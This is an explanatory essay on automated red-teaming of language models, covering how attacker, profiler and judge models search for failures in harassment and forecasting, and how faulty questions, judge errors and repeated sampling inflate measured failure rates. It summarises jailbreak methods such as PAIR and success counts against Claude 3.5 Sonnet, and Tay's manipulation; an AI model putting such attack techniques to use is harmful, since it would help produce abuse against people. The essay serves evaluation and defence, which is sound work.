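# Automated red-teaming of language models for online harassment and forecasting: coverage, validity and limits

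## What automated red-teaming produces and what has to be checked

Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its faults before other people run into them. To red-team a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, a tester usually writes questions or requests, reads the replies, and records those in which the model insults someone, leaks private data, gets a fact wrong or does something else its developer would not want. In automated red-teaming, a second language model writes the questions, and a third usually checks the replies. The result is a list of questions and bad replies, sometimes thousands of them, often with a summary of what the questions have in common. Not every entry is a fault in the model, and even a very long list can miss most of the faults.

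### From hand-written attacks to automated search

Microsoft's Twitter bot Tay is the usual cautionary example. Microsoft released it in 2016 and took it down within 16 hours, after hostile users got it to send racist and sexually charged tweets to more than 50,000 followers. Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but overlooked this one. For years afterwards, testers relied mainly on paid people to think up attacks. This works, but the expense limits the number and variety of attacks.

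In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) proposed having a language model write the attacks instead. In their procedure, developed at DeepMind, one model generates test questions, the model under test replies, and a classifier (a program trained to sort text into categories) marks the replies it predicts to be harmful. They tried it on a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. Given a one-line prompt, the generating model wrote half a million questions to open a conversation, and the classifier marked 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) as offensive.

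Reinforcement learning, which here rewarded the generating model whenever the classifier judged a reply offensive, then raised the rate of offensive replies further. In the most aggressive setting the rate passed 40%, but 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible" because the generating model had settled on variations of one question, what a person would do if nobody could see them. The rate can therefore rise more than tenfold while the questions become far less varied, and the rate alone doesn't show this.

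Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) used people as the attackers. It compared four types of model at three sizes and found that models trained on human feedback became harder to attack successfully as their size increased, while the other types showed no trend with size. *Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) raises a more basic objection to the 2022 automated recipe, which starts with a ready-made classifier and so assumes that the failure is already known and defined. The search is then for rare examples of that failure, but language models often fail in ways that nobody had described beforehand.

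Later work changed the information that the generating model starts with. In *Adaptively evaluating models with task elicitation*, Brown, Balehannina and colleagues (2025) present a method, task elicitation, in which the generating model first studies mistakes that the model under test has already made. The version published at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, is *Adaptively profiling models with task elicitation* (2025). It reports hundreds of describable weaknesses in domains from forecasting to online harassment. The models tested date from 2024 and early 2025, so the scores are out of date, but the problems of checking them remain. Automated red-teaming is still in use. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes an automated red-teamer that OpenAI used in training and evaluating GPT-5.6, after using its precursors in training every production model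 since GPT-5.2.

### One question about raindrops

One of Brown and colleagues' examples is a multiple-choice question about the shape of a falling raindrop. This harmless question is enough to introduce the vocabulary.

The *target model* is the language model under test, in this case GPT-4o-mini. The *seed dataset* is the existing test whose results start the search. Here that is TruthfulQA, a collection of questions on which popular misconceptions invite a wrong answer. The target model works through the seed dataset, and the testers keep its answers along with the reasoning it wrote out. A second model, the *profiler*, receives a sample of this material, proposes a weakness, and writes a new question aimed at it. (The first version of the paper called the profiler an "evaluator agent".)

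The next step uses a *judge model*. The term covers two different jobs, so it helps to check which one a paper is describing. For the raindrop question, the judge model decides whether the new question is clear, correct and of the right kind. In a harassment test, it also decides whether the target model's reply counts as a failure.

If the question passes and the target model's answer does not match the answer key, the testers have a *candidate failure*. When many candidate failures resemble each other, the testers can describe the group in plain language. This description is an *elicited task*, and one example from the paper is "Distinguishing nuances or misconceptions around science". Developers would most want this result because it identifies a kind of question to worry about rather than a single bad answer.

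The options for the raindrop question are a teardrop, a hamburger bun, a cylinder, and "different shapes". *Raindrops are Different Shapes* is a page for schools from the United States Geological Survey (USGS). Its title matches the last option, but it describes the common raindrop as shaped like a hamburger bun. According to USGS's *Raindrop shape is determined by drop size, and air resistance*, drops with a radius under 1 millimetre are spheres, larger ones look like buns, and those beyond about 4.5 millimetres distort into something like a parachute and break up. A target model could therefore choose either the bun or "different shapes" with support from a respectable source, but the answer key can accept only one. The printed question also labels both the cylinder and "different shapes" as C. If that error was in the test itself and not only in the typesetting, a program that scores by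 matching letters could not distinguish those two answers.

### Genuine failures and artefacts

A candidate failure is a *genuine failure* if the question is sound, the scoring is correct and the result repeats. Otherwise, it is an *artefact* of a faulty question, incorrect scoring or chance.

Some prompts used to test for harmful behaviour don't ask for anything harmful. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examined 160 prompts that Chu and colleagues had built to violate the usage policies of large AI providers. Some asked for ordinary information, such as how a paid subscription to an adult website works. Of the ten prompts under "political activities", they judged that one would clearly lead a compliant model to break OpenAI's policy, seven were borderline, and two were plainly fine. Chu and colleagues had reported a success rate of over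 80% in that category against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and had concluded that the models failed to respect an explicit ban. Much of that success rate may instead come from models answering questions that they were allowed to answer.

Scoring errors are harder to see, because they leave no odd-looking question behind. Let α be the true share of replies that are failures. Let TPR, the true positive rate, be the share of real failures that the judge model marks, and FPR, the false positive rate, the share of acceptable replies that it marks by mistake. The rate that testers should expect to measure is then

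TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

When failures are rare, false positives can outnumber the real failures a judge model catches. Suppose a target model fails 1% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of those failures but wrongly flags 3% of the other responses. The measured failure rate is then 0.9% plus 2.97%, or just under 3.9%, and about three in four candidate failures are artefacts. The DeepMind experiment measured a similar rate, 3.7%, and that rate alone cannot show whether its candidates were mostly real failures or mostly artefacts. Where a classifier produces many false positives, Perez and colleagues advise using it only to surface candidates for people or other classifiers to confirm.

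Knowing that a judge model is accurate overall doesn't help much, because it can make different kinds of errors on different target models. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two target models both fail exactly half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on each. The measured failure rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge's errors are mostly missed failures on the first model and mostly false alarms on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often classified a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely made this mistake with other models.

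Success rates also depend on how many times each prompt is tried. Language models normally pick their words partly at random, so the same question can draw a good reply on one try and a bad one on the next. One design that Chouldechova and colleagues examine collected 392 replies to each prompt, used a scoring model to pick the most harmful-looking one, and counted a success if the judge marked that reply as harmful. If a prompt draws a bad reply only 1% of the time, the probability of at least one bad reply in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also ran their own experiment on Llama 2 7B Chat, a small model from Meta. Chu and colleagues had reported that plain prompts, with no attack added, succeeded against this model 31% of the time when each prompt got one try. With 50 tries per prompt and a more random sampling setting, the figure was 83%. The two teams'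 judges were not identical, but that is unlikely to explain most of the difference.

A failure that appears once in a hundred tries is still real, and a developer should care about it, because it would occur about ten thousand times in a million conversations. A report that a model fails on a question should therefore say how often, and a claim that the result repeats should give the rate on fresh tries. This is more pressing with an adaptive search, which keeps the questions that drew a failure, including some that did so by chance. Forecasts are especially noisy, so Brown and colleagues take five answers to each question instead of one.

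### Coverage needs a stated domain

Even if every entry on the list survives these checks, it is still unclear how much the search missed. *Coverage* is the share of the failures in a stated domain that a search has found. Testers cannot measure it directly because they do not know how many failures exist, so they use proxies, such as how much the questions differ from one another.

The words "in a stated domain" matter because a share can only be calculated against a defined whole. "Online harassment" is not specific enough because it leaves open which languages count, whether the unit is one message or a long campaign, who the victims are, and how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova and colleagues ask testers to fix in advance the criterion for success, the distribution of requests from which the test prompts come, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Brown and colleagues'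 harassment test uses 300 invented victims whose attributes follow recent United States census data. That choice is reasonable, but even a perfect search of that domain would leave harassment in other countries unexamined.

If no test question draws a harmful reply, Perez and colleagues count this as evidence of low risk only for the distribution of cases they tested. Their comparison with human attackers suggests that a single method can miss many cases. In a dataset of questions from paid adversaries, 36% of the questions were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of the generating model's questions with plain sampling and at most 19% with reinforcement learning. People and models were trying different things, and the paper recommends using both. In DeepMind's summary of the work, Perez and colleagues call the method one of many components needed to find and reduce harms.

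Scoring errors also lower coverage when the judge model misses a failure and leaves it off the list. Someone reviewing the list may catch a false alarm, but can't see the failures that were missed.

### What to ask of a result

How much checking a result needs depends on what someone wants to conclude from it. Chouldechova and colleagues distinguish red-teaming used as an existence proof from other uses, because one confirmed reply is enough to show that a model can produce a certain kind of abuse. A failure rate, or a claim that one model is safer than another, needs far more checking.

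1. Is the question sound? It should have one defensible answer or, in a test of harm, be a request that a model really ought to refuse. The profiler's own opinion is not enough.
2. Is the scoring right? The thing to look for is a written definition of failure, and the judge model's error rates on replies from this particular target model.
3. Does the failure repeat? Testers should give the number of fresh tries and the number that failed, not the worst reply from a long run.
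4. What did the search leave out? This takes a stated domain, and some account of whether a thousand failures are a thousand findings or one finding in a thousand wordings.
5. How far does the finding carry? It may or may not hold for later versions of the model, for ordinary users, or for other models. *Transfer* is the name for how often questions written against one model also make another fail.

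### Why harassment and forecasting

Most tests of language models have an answer key, though the raindrop example shows that the key can be wrong. Tests for harassment and forecasting have no key when they are run, for opposite reasons.

Whether a message is harassment is a matter of judgement. The same sentence can be a joke between friends and cruel to a stranger, and sensible people disagree about cases in the middle. Chouldechova and colleagues place hate speech and stereotyping among the risks whose definitions people contest. They conclude that nobody can say how accurate a judge model is until testers write down what counts. Waiting will not resolve the disagreement over definitions. The request to the target model may be clear, but the reply is still hard to score.

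A forecast does have a right answer eventually. If a model gives a 70% probability to an election result, the election will take place, and over many such questions one can see whether the model's probabilities were any good. But the events may be months or years away, by which time the model is probably out of use. Brown and colleagues therefore use a *consistency check*, a test of whether a model's probabilities for related questions obey the rules of probability. The rule they use is

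P(A) × P(B|A) = P(A and B),

where P(B|A) is the probability of B if A happens. Say a model puts the chance of rain tomorrow at 50%, and the chance of a late train, if it rains, at 40%. It is then committed to 20% for rain and a late train together. If it answers 35%, the three numbers cannot all be right, and one knows this today, without looking at the sky. A violation score turns the size of the mismatch into a number.

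In forecasting, the scoring is arithmetic, so the problems lie in the questions and in what the results mean. If the third question doesn't join exactly the two events in the first and second, the mismatch is the question writer's fault. The model's answers also vary from one try to the next, so a gap may be noise. And a model can pass the check while forecasting very badly. Probabilities of 90%, 90% and 81% satisfy the rule exactly, even if neither event ever happens. Brown and colleagues chose this check partly because earlier work had found that its results correlate with forecasting accuracy on questions that have since resolved. That correlation is a reason to take a violation seriously as a warning about the forecaster, although the violation itself shows only that three numbers contradict each other.

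## Running the search for failures

Task elicitation starts with an existing test and produces a short list of descriptions of the target model's weaknesses, such as the one about misconceptions around science. It combines two older ideas by using new questions to test a proposed weakness. In some earlier methods, a model reads the target model's answers and describes the target's weaknesses. Brown and colleagues point out that these methods work from a single set of answers and never try new questions to check the description. Other methods keep writing harder questions, but the resulting score is difficult to interpret because these methods select questions for their difficulty.

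### From seed answers to a new question

The testers define the domain with the seed dataset and a rubric, a written description of the kind of question that belongs in the domain. For TruthfulQA, the rubric might specify multiple-choice questions that draw dishonest or made-up answers from the target model. The target model then answers the seed questions, and a judge model scores the replies if the dataset has no answer key.

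A narrow seed dataset narrows the search for failures. In the first version of the paper, the legal seed consisted of four tasks about merger agreements from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. These tasks can provide the profiler with a good deal of information about how the target model handles exceptions in a merger contract, but no examples of mistakes about criminal law.

For each new question, the profiler receives some seed questions that the target model answered correctly and some that it got wrong. The correct answers help to show where a weakness stops. For example, if a model misreads sarcastic compliments but rates plain insults correctly, its problem is probably tone and not rudeness in general.

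The profiler generates a hypothesis before it writes the question. In Brown and colleagues' cultural politeness domain, the target model rates remarks in four languages from −2 (very impolite) to +2 (very polite). With GPT-4o-mini as the target, the profiler hypothesized that the model often rates subtle sarcasm as neutral or polite. It then wrote a remark saying that finding vague opinions whenever one looks for reliable information is "just fantastic". The profiler rated the remark −1, but GPT-4o-mini rated it +1.

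Stating the hypothesis first makes the question a small test of a prediction, although one wrong answer is weak support. Ten sarcastic remarks that differ in language, length and subject would be a much better test. The profiler also supplied the "correct" rating, so a mistake in that rating would look just like a successful prediction.

### Which examples help the profiler

Brown and colleagues compared three ways of choosing what to show the profiler, GPT-4o. In the first, it received the target model's reasoning and labels marking the answers as right or wrong. In the second, it received only the labels. The third picked questions at random. They measured the results by win rate, where a higher score means harder questions.

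The reasoning consistently led to harder questions in the legal domain but did not help on TruthfulQA or politeness. A likely explanation is that answering a legal question involves checking several conditions, so the profiler can see which one the target model got wrong, while rating politeness or answering a question about a popular misconception involves few steps to inspect. But with one profiler and a single dataset of each kind, this is a guess. The win rate also has a built-in weakness, because a question with a wrong answer key counts as hard for any model that knows the right answer.

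In *ProEval*, a Google DeepMind framework, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found similarly uneven effects when they used a model's reasoning for a different task, estimating its average score from a few answers. On ToxicChat, a set of user messages for testing toxicity detection, appending the reasoning to the question cut the estimation error from 0.125 to 0.064. On law questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, the same change raised the error from 0.080 to 0.272. Both results are reasons to try a new domain with and without reasoning before paying for the longer prompts, though neither shows whether reasoning helps a profiler write questions.

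Retrieving examples by similarity had mixed effects in Brown and colleagues' tests. Starting from known successes seems to matter more, at least for jailbreaking, which means getting a model to ignore its safety training. Brown and colleagues gave the attacking model examples of earlier successful attacks and tested it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 50 harmful requests. It succeeded on 16 (32%). PAIR, a method that repeatedly rewrites a prompt using a judge model's feedback, succeeded on 6 (12%) with the same attacking model. Only the first method started with successful attacks, so the gap may reflect those examples more than a better search.

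A stronger profiler also helps. In forecasting, replacing Llama 3.1 70B with DeepSeek-R1 as the profiler nearly doubled the inconsistency the questions exposed, so a search may find little only because its profiler is weak.

### Filters and yield

Most of the profiler's proposals never reach the final list. A judge model first checks whether each proposed question is correct. In the legal domain, it compares the question with real ones from the seed dataset and rates it as correct, acceptable with minor issues, or significantly flawed. A question with minor factual errors can still be rated acceptable.

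Multiple-choice questions also go through a self-check, in which the model that writes them scores each proposed question for correctness (0 or 1) and difficulty (0 to 5). The instructions define the combined score inconsistently, first as a sum out of ten and then as a product, which cannot exceed five. The worked examples use the product, so a question with a wrong answer key scores zero however difficult it is.

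The diversity filter removes near-copies. An embedding model turns each question into a list of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar meanings. The filter compares these lists by cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two of them point in almost the same direction. This works well for questions that differ only in a name or a date. It is less useful when the same trap appears in a merger contract and a tenancy agreement, because the wording and subject differ even though the weakness may be the same.

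According to the first version of the paper, the judge model removes 40–70% of proposals and the diversity filter another 20–50%. Suppose the second figure applies to the questions that the judge model lets through. Of 100 proposals, 30 to 60 pass the judge model, and the diversity filter then leaves

- at worst, 30 × 0.5 = 15 questions
- at best, 60 × 0.8 = 48 questions.

If both percentages were instead shares of the original 100 questions, the two filters would together remove 120 at the upper ends of their ranges, which is impossible. But the ranges may come from different domains, so the two filters might not reach their maximums together.

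These 15 to 48 questions have passed the filters, but the target model may still answer them correctly. If it gets half of them wrong, 100 proposals yield 7 to 24 candidate failures.

Brown and colleagues describe the final selection in two ways. In the main text, they keep only the questions that the target model answered incorrectly. In the pseudocode, they add each question that passes the correctness and diversity checks to the new set before the target model answers it. The second procedure also keeps the questions that the model answered correctly, so testers can calculate the share of accepted questions it failed, which they can't do from a list of failures alone.

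### Feeding results back

The search is adaptive because the target model's answers to new questions are supposed to guide the questions that follow. In the pseudocode, each round ends by updating a written profile of the target model with newly found weaknesses and patterns in its reasoning. The next round draws its examples from the original seed dataset again. The pseudocode does not specify how the updated profile enters the profiler's next prompt, and anyone rebuilding the method has to decide this. (The forecasting version does return the results to the profiler explicitly.)

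If the new failures become examples for the next round, the profiler can build on a promising result, but it may also produce only variations of its first success for the rest of the run. Reinforcement learning similarly pushed Perez and colleagues' question writer towards questions about being invisible. If the examples always come from the seed dataset, the search stays broader but is slower to develop anything that is only faintly present there.

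### From questions to elicited tasks

The last step turns the surviving questions into plain-language descriptions, using a method called dataset featurization. The method first joins each question to the hypothesis behind it. A language model then proposes features of each joined text, such as "repeats an unverified claim" or "concerns a merger agreement". Many of these features mean nearly the same thing, so a clustering algorithm groups them and reduces them to as many features as there are texts.

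The method then builds the final list one feature at a time, and chooses each feature by how well it helps a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to predict the texts. The measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens (words or pieces of words) x₁, …, xₙ and a set of features φ, it is

exp( −(1/n) × Σ log p(xₜ | φ, x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) ).

A perplexity of 8 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Dividing by n stops long texts from scoring worse just because they are long. At each step, the method adds each remaining feature in turn and keeps the one that most lowers the perplexity of the whole dataset.

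This criterion doesn't measure why the target model failed. "Concerns a merger agreement" could greatly lower the perplexity because it helps to predict pages of contract language, while "contains an exception that reverses the general rule" may describe the actual weakness but predict few of the words. The text also includes the hypotheses, so a mistaken explanation that the profiler repeats fifty times can become an elicited task even though the questions don't support it. A simple check is to write new questions that fit the finished description and similar ones that don't, then see whether the target model fails more often on those that fit.

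Brown and colleagues then sort the elicited tasks by novelty. A task ranks high if it orders the models differently from the seed dataset, for example when a strong model fails it and weaker ones do not. For hallucination, a task about attention to detail ranks low because only the weaker models fail it, while one about repeating unverified statements ranks high because o3-mini fails it. This is a sensible way to find surprises, but the top-ranked task may be neither the most common failure nor the most harmful.

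### What a run costs

The first version reports that the search uses around one million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens for 40 questions, and the later version reports about 50 questions for the same number of tokens. That is 20,000 to 25,000 input tokens and 200 to 250 output tokens per question. The input is much larger because the profiler's prompts contain the examples and the target model's reasoning.

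The output figure of 10,000 tokens is probably too low for a whole run. If 40 questions survive at a yield of 15–48%, the profiler must have written 83 to 267 proposals, which leaves only 37 to 120 tokens for each. That is too few for a hypothesis, a question and its answer options, let alone a passage from a contract. Either the figure excludes rejected proposals or it is only a rough order of magnitude.

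Even so, the search is cheap to run. Brown and colleagues extended a politeness run to 160 questions without seeing difficulty and diversity level off. A run of that length would take about four million input tokens at the same rate. Checking the questions by hand is likely to cost more, since someone who spends five minutes on each of 50 questions needs more than four hours.

### Other ways to search

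Brown and colleagues take their written rubric, filtering and novelty ranking from AutoBencher, an earlier system that looks for difficult and unusual questions and returns a new test set. Self-Challenge, from 2024, looks for patterns in questions that a model already gets wrong, and returns them with new questions that fit. Investigator agents are models trained to draw out particular kinds of behaviour, from harmful replies to logical inconsistencies. In Brown and colleagues' comparison, these agents write new questions but do not describe the target model.

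Several systems from 2026 give more attention to where the search should go next. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, arrange the questions in a tree, with each new question branching from an earlier one. A "macro" search shows the question writer one representative of each group of existing questions and asks for something on a different topic. A "micro" search stays close to an existing question and changes details such as names. To decide which branch to extend, ProbeLLM gives each question v below a parent u the score

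p(v) + β × √( ln N(u) / N(v) ).

Here p(v) is the share of failures among the new questions already generated from v, N counts how often the search has extended a question, and β sets the weight on exploration. If the search has extended question A 20 times and found 12 failures, and question B 4 times and found 2, their failure rates are 60% and 50%. With 24 extensions in total and β = 1, A scores about 1.00 and B about 1.39, so the search tries B next because it has extended B fewer times. With β = 0.1, it would choose A. Task elicitation has no such rule and relies on the profiler's prompt and the diversity filter to spread the search out.

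ProbeLLM also groups failures differently. GPT-5.2 first describes what went wrong in each answer, so questions can be clustered by error as well as by topic. The summarising model then receives typical failures from a cluster and failures at its edge, each paired with the most similar question that the target model answered correctly. These pairs provide evidence about where the weakness ends. Dataset featurization lacks this evidence if the testers keep only failures.

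With GPT-5.2 writing the questions, Llama 3.1 8B, the target model, incorrectly answered 86% of ProbeLLM's questions seeded from MMLU. The rate was 67% for AutoDetect, an earlier weakness finder, and 46% for PAIR. PAIR's reported "attack success rate" in this test was higher, at about 95%, because PAIR can keep rewriting a question until the model gets it wrong. Almost every starting question may therefore eventually lead to a wrong answer, although fewer than half of the questions tried do.

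ProbeLLM's clustering still left 37% of this model's failures and 50.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ungrouped. Huang, Jiang and colleagues treat a high rate of ungrouped failures as a sign of spurious discoveries, but some of these failures may be real and the search found them only once.

Each test case cost less than ten cents. DeepSeek-V3.2 failed 36% of the MMLU-based questions, so a candidate failure for this model cost at most about 28 cents. The question writer can search the web and run Python code to establish the right answer, which should remove many faulty questions. But the method requires questions with a verifiable answer, which rules out harassment and unresolved forecasts.

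ProEval tries to predict failures before asking the target model anything. It fits a statistical model, a Gaussian process, to earlier results from other models or on similar questions. For an untested question x, this gives an expected failure score μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). ProEval considers the questions for which

μ(x) + βσ(x) ≥ λ,

where λ is the score that counts as a failure, and picks the one with the greatest uncertainty. Suppose β is 0 and λ is 0.5. A question with an expected score of 0.55 and an uncertainty of 0.3 then comes before one with 0.9 and 0.1, because its answer will probably teach the testers more.

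A language model writes new questions using the selected ones as examples. Huang, Zeng and colleagues noticed that it tends to copy the examples' subject, so problems about counting apples lead to more problems about apples. They therefore choose a topic separately and tell the model to carry the examples' difficulty over to that topic. They report failure rates about two to five times those of other generation methods. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on arithmetic and on questions that need several unstated steps of reasoning, so the results don't show how well the method would work for harassment.

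Unlike task elicitation, ProEval also estimates the target model's average score on a stated set of questions. Testers need this estimate because they can learn little from deliberately hard questions about how often the model fails on ordinary ones. ProEval needed 8 to 65 times fewer answers than competing methods to come within one percentage point of the true value. However, it relies on earlier results from other models, and using models that behave differently from the target could raise the error up to a hundredfold. It gives no estimate when it finds fewer than three suitable models. The hardest case for ProEval is a new model that fails in new ways, which may be the kind testers care about most.

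The question writer can also learn through training. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to train a model to question systems that read images as well as text. The trained model found 126 failures, against 109 for the best alternative, and 11 kinds of skill that no other method had reached. Some of these skills appeared only late in training, after the model had exploited the simpler weaknesses. The gain in the number of failures is modest, so the new skills are the better reason to train a question writer, if checking confirms them.

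*FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) groups existing questions by which models pass or fail them, without writing new ones. Two questions about unrelated subjects can belong to the same group because the same models fail both. With 2,664 questions and 18 models, a sample of 50 questions chosen with the help of these groups reached a rank agreement of 0.81, where 1 is perfect, against 0.34 for a random sample. The groups depend less on a profiler's theory of the weakness, but a shared pattern of failure still needs an explanation. For example, questions with wrong answer keys could form their own group, because the best models would tend to fail them together.

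The designs leave different work for the person who checks the results.

| Design | Searches for | Returns | Main thing left to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task elicitation | Questions near weaknesses in the seed answers | Questions and descriptions of groups | Answer keys, and whether the descriptions predict new failures |
| AutoBencher | Difficult and unusual questions | A new test set | What the wrong answers have in common |
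| Self-Challenge | Questions that fit known errors | Error patterns and questions | Whether the patterns hold beyond the starting errors |
| Investigator agents | Prompts that draw out a chosen behaviour | Prompts that worked | How often they work, and what they share |
| ProbeLLM | Wrong answers to verifiable questions | Described groups of failures | The tool-checked answers, and the ungrouped failures |
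| ProEval | Likely failures that are still uncertain | Failures and an estimated average score | Whether the earlier results suit this target model |
| FailureScope | Existing questions that the same models fail | A classification of failures | Why those models fail together |

Task elicitation is the easier way to start exploring a domain with no answer key, because a judge model can score the seed replies. ProbeLLM's design gives the checkers more information when a program or a reliable source can determine the correct answer.

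### Records to keep during the search

Some steps take very little effort during a run but are hard to make up for afterwards. The first is to save the rejected questions, with the reason for each rejection. At the yields above, the search discards between 52 and 85 of every 100 proposed questions. If the judge model tends to reject sound questions on one subject, the target model will appear from the final list to have no weakness there. A person can discover this by reading a random sample of the saved rejections.

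The self-check should also report the two parts of its score separately. It currently outputs their product and a brief explanation, so a zero can mean either that the question is wrong or that it is correct but trivially easy. Someone auditing the filter has to work out which from the explanation.

Questions that the target model answered correctly should be recorded in as much detail as its failures. They are needed to calculate a failure rate, and the near misses among them help to show where a weakness begins and ends. ProbeLLM stores the question, the reference answer, the target model's reply and the verdict for every test case, whether or not the model failed.

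Complete replies matter because testers may later distrust the judge model. In one part of Saban's work, on 630 records of attacks against AI agents, the success rate based on a language-model judge differed from the rate in real execution by 73 to 100 percentage points. Testers who keep complete replies can rescore a run with a better judge model or human readers. If they kept only the label "failure", they would have to repeat the search, perhaps after the developer had changed or withdrawn the target model.

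The archive should also include the exact prompts (with any hidden instructions), the examples the profiler saw, the model versions and the sampling settings. Without them, someone who cannot reproduce a failure won't know whether chance or a difference in the set-up is the reason. Recording the round in which each question appeared would show whether later questions were found independently or were variations on an early success.

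For harassment, such an archive contains abusive text and working methods for producing it. Huang, Jiang and colleagues recommend withholding the most dangerous prompts and publishing summaries of the failures instead. The testers and authorized outside checkers can keep the complete records.

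## Checking that the questions are sound

A few unsound questions, such as ones with a wrong answer key, shift the average score on an ordinary test slightly. They do more damage in a search for failures, because testers study only the questions that the target model is marked as getting wrong, and an unsound question is much more likely to be one of them.

### Why failures collect faulty questions

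Suppose that a share d of the accepted questions is faulty, and that the target model fails faulty questions at a rate g and sound ones at a rate f. Of all the accepted questions, dg are then faulty ones that the model fails, and (1 − d)f are sound ones that it fails. The faulty share of the candidate failures is

dg / (dg + (1 − d)f).

In a set of 1,000 questions with d at 10% and g at 60%, the 100 faulty questions produce 60 candidate failures. A target model that fails 30% of the 900 sound questions adds another 270, so 60 of the 330 candidate failures, or 18%, are artefacts. A better model that fails only 5% of the sound questions adds 45, so 60 of the 105, or 57%, are artefacts. The questions are the same in both cases, so the second list of failures is less reliable only because the target model is better.

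| Failure rate on sound questions (f) | Artefacts if 10% of questions are faulty | Artefacts if 2% are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 18% | 4% |
| 10% | 40% | 11% |
| 5% | 57% | 20% |
| 1% | 87% | 55% |

(Both columns assume that the target model fails 60% of the faulty questions.)

It can help to write the same thing as odds. Among the candidate failures, the ratio of faulty to sound questions is

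d/(1 − d) × g/f.

If a new model fails sound questions a fifth as often as the old one, the odds that an accepted question is faulty must fall to a fifth to keep the list as reliable. Anyone who reruns a 2025 method on a 2026 model has this problem. A filter that was good enough for GPT-4o-mini could leave mostly artefacts when the target is much stronger.

The rate g probably doesn't stay at 60% either. If the answer key is wrong, a model that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so better models should fail such questions more often. With g at 90% and f at 5%, two thirds of the candidate failures are artefacts.

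Wrong answer keys can also affect how Brown and colleagues rank elicited tasks by novelty. A task that strong models fail and weaker ones pass may reveal a surprising weakness in the strong models, but it may also have a wrong answer key. If the key contains a common misconception, a weak model that repeats it will pass, while a strong model that answers correctly will fail. The tasks at the top of a novelty ranking therefore need their answer keys checked first.

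Repeating the question doesn't expose this kind of artefact. A model that knows the right answer will disagree with a wrong key on nearly every attempt, so the "failure" may look more stable than a genuine one. When the profiler uses earlier failures as examples, it can also copy their faults. In forecasting, Brown and colleagues finish a run by asking the profiler for about 30 close variants of the questions that worked best. If one of the original questions has a fault, its variants are likely to have it too.

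### What audits of hard questions found

Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, looked for difficult tasks and found that many were broken. They started with 6,627 tasks from 54 tests for AI agents (models that carry out work with tools) and kept the 1,311 on which three leading models succeeded in at most a third of 18 attempts. Gemini 3 Flash then audited these automatically, using a rubric to check whether the instructions matched the grading and whether the difficulty was real. It passed 307 tasks, which fourteen people reviewed under the same rubric, keeping a little over 110.

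In this human audit, the reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hardest candidates as broken rather than difficult. If that means a third of the 307 tasks, the automatic auditor that was supposed to remove broken tasks had missed about 100. The reviewers dropped nearly 200 tasks in all, so they presumably rejected the others for different reasons, such as the wrong kind of difficulty.

Some of the broken tasks were impossible. In four tasks from the GAIA2 test, the grading program waited for simulated events that the software never triggered, so every attempt ran out of time. The fault was in the adapter that Shi and colleagues used to run GAIA2 on their own system, so a sound question can also become faulty when it is moved to another system. Other tasks were possible, but the grader rejected good work. One programming task required particular labels and log messages that the instructions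 never mentioned. Another, which involved translating C to Rust, accepted only solutions with the same interface as the reference solution, even if a different one was correct and safe.

A modest fault rate in the whole collection can mean a high one among the hardest tasks. If a third of the 1,311 hard tasks were broken, those 437 tasks would make up under 7% of the original 6,627, so a random sample from the whole collection might look fairly clean. The real number of broken tasks could be higher, since the automatic audit had already removed some before the human audit.

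OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, released in February 2026, found an even higher share of flawed problems. In this benchmark, a model fixes problems in real software projects, and test programs check the fixes. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) and The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* cover the audit.

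That is about 82 faulty problems. The whole set has 500, so the overall fault rate is at least about 16%. Some of the other 362 problems may be faulty too, but the audit doesn't give their rate. The 59.4% figure is right for someone studying the problems that models often fail, but quoting it as the fault rate of the entire benchmark would be a mistake.

The audits covered programming and agent tasks, which have more parts that can break than a short multiple-choice question. But a profiler is instructed to write difficult questions, and usually no expert reviews them before they are given to the target model. The audits are good evidence that faults are more common among the hardest items. They can't establish the fault rate for task elicitation, so somebody has to check those questions directly.

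### Faults in the printed examples

Brown and colleagues print a generated question about a merger agreement with its answer key and the reasoning behind the key, so a reader can check it. In such an agreement, the seller makes statements about its accounts, contracts and other affairs, and the buyer can refuse to complete the deal if the statements are untrue. The question asks how accurate they must be. In simplified form, the options are

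- A: accurate in all respects, "without regard to any exceptions"
- B: accurate in all material respects, with room for minor inaccuracies
- C: accurate in all respects, except where the agreement notes otherwise.

The answer marked correct is A, but the clause makes an exception for inaccuracies that cause no serious damage to the company (a "Company Material Adverse Effect") and are unlikely to cause any later. A small mistake in the accounts would therefore not let the buyer withdraw. A second exception limits any statement made as of a particular date to that date.

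The mistake probably comes from another phrase in the clause, "without regard to any qualifications as to materiality". This phrase removes the qualifications inside the individual statements so that materiality isn't tested twice, but the exception for the statements as a whole still applies. The reasoning printed with the key mentions that exception but dismisses it because the language suggests "a strict standard".

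None of the three options describes the clause exactly. C is the closest, B is arguable, and the clause most clearly rules out A. A related seed question in the profiler's example prompt includes the option "another materiality standard", which would have fitted this clause well, but the new question omits it. C is a better answer than the profiler's, but a target model that chose it would be scored as failing.

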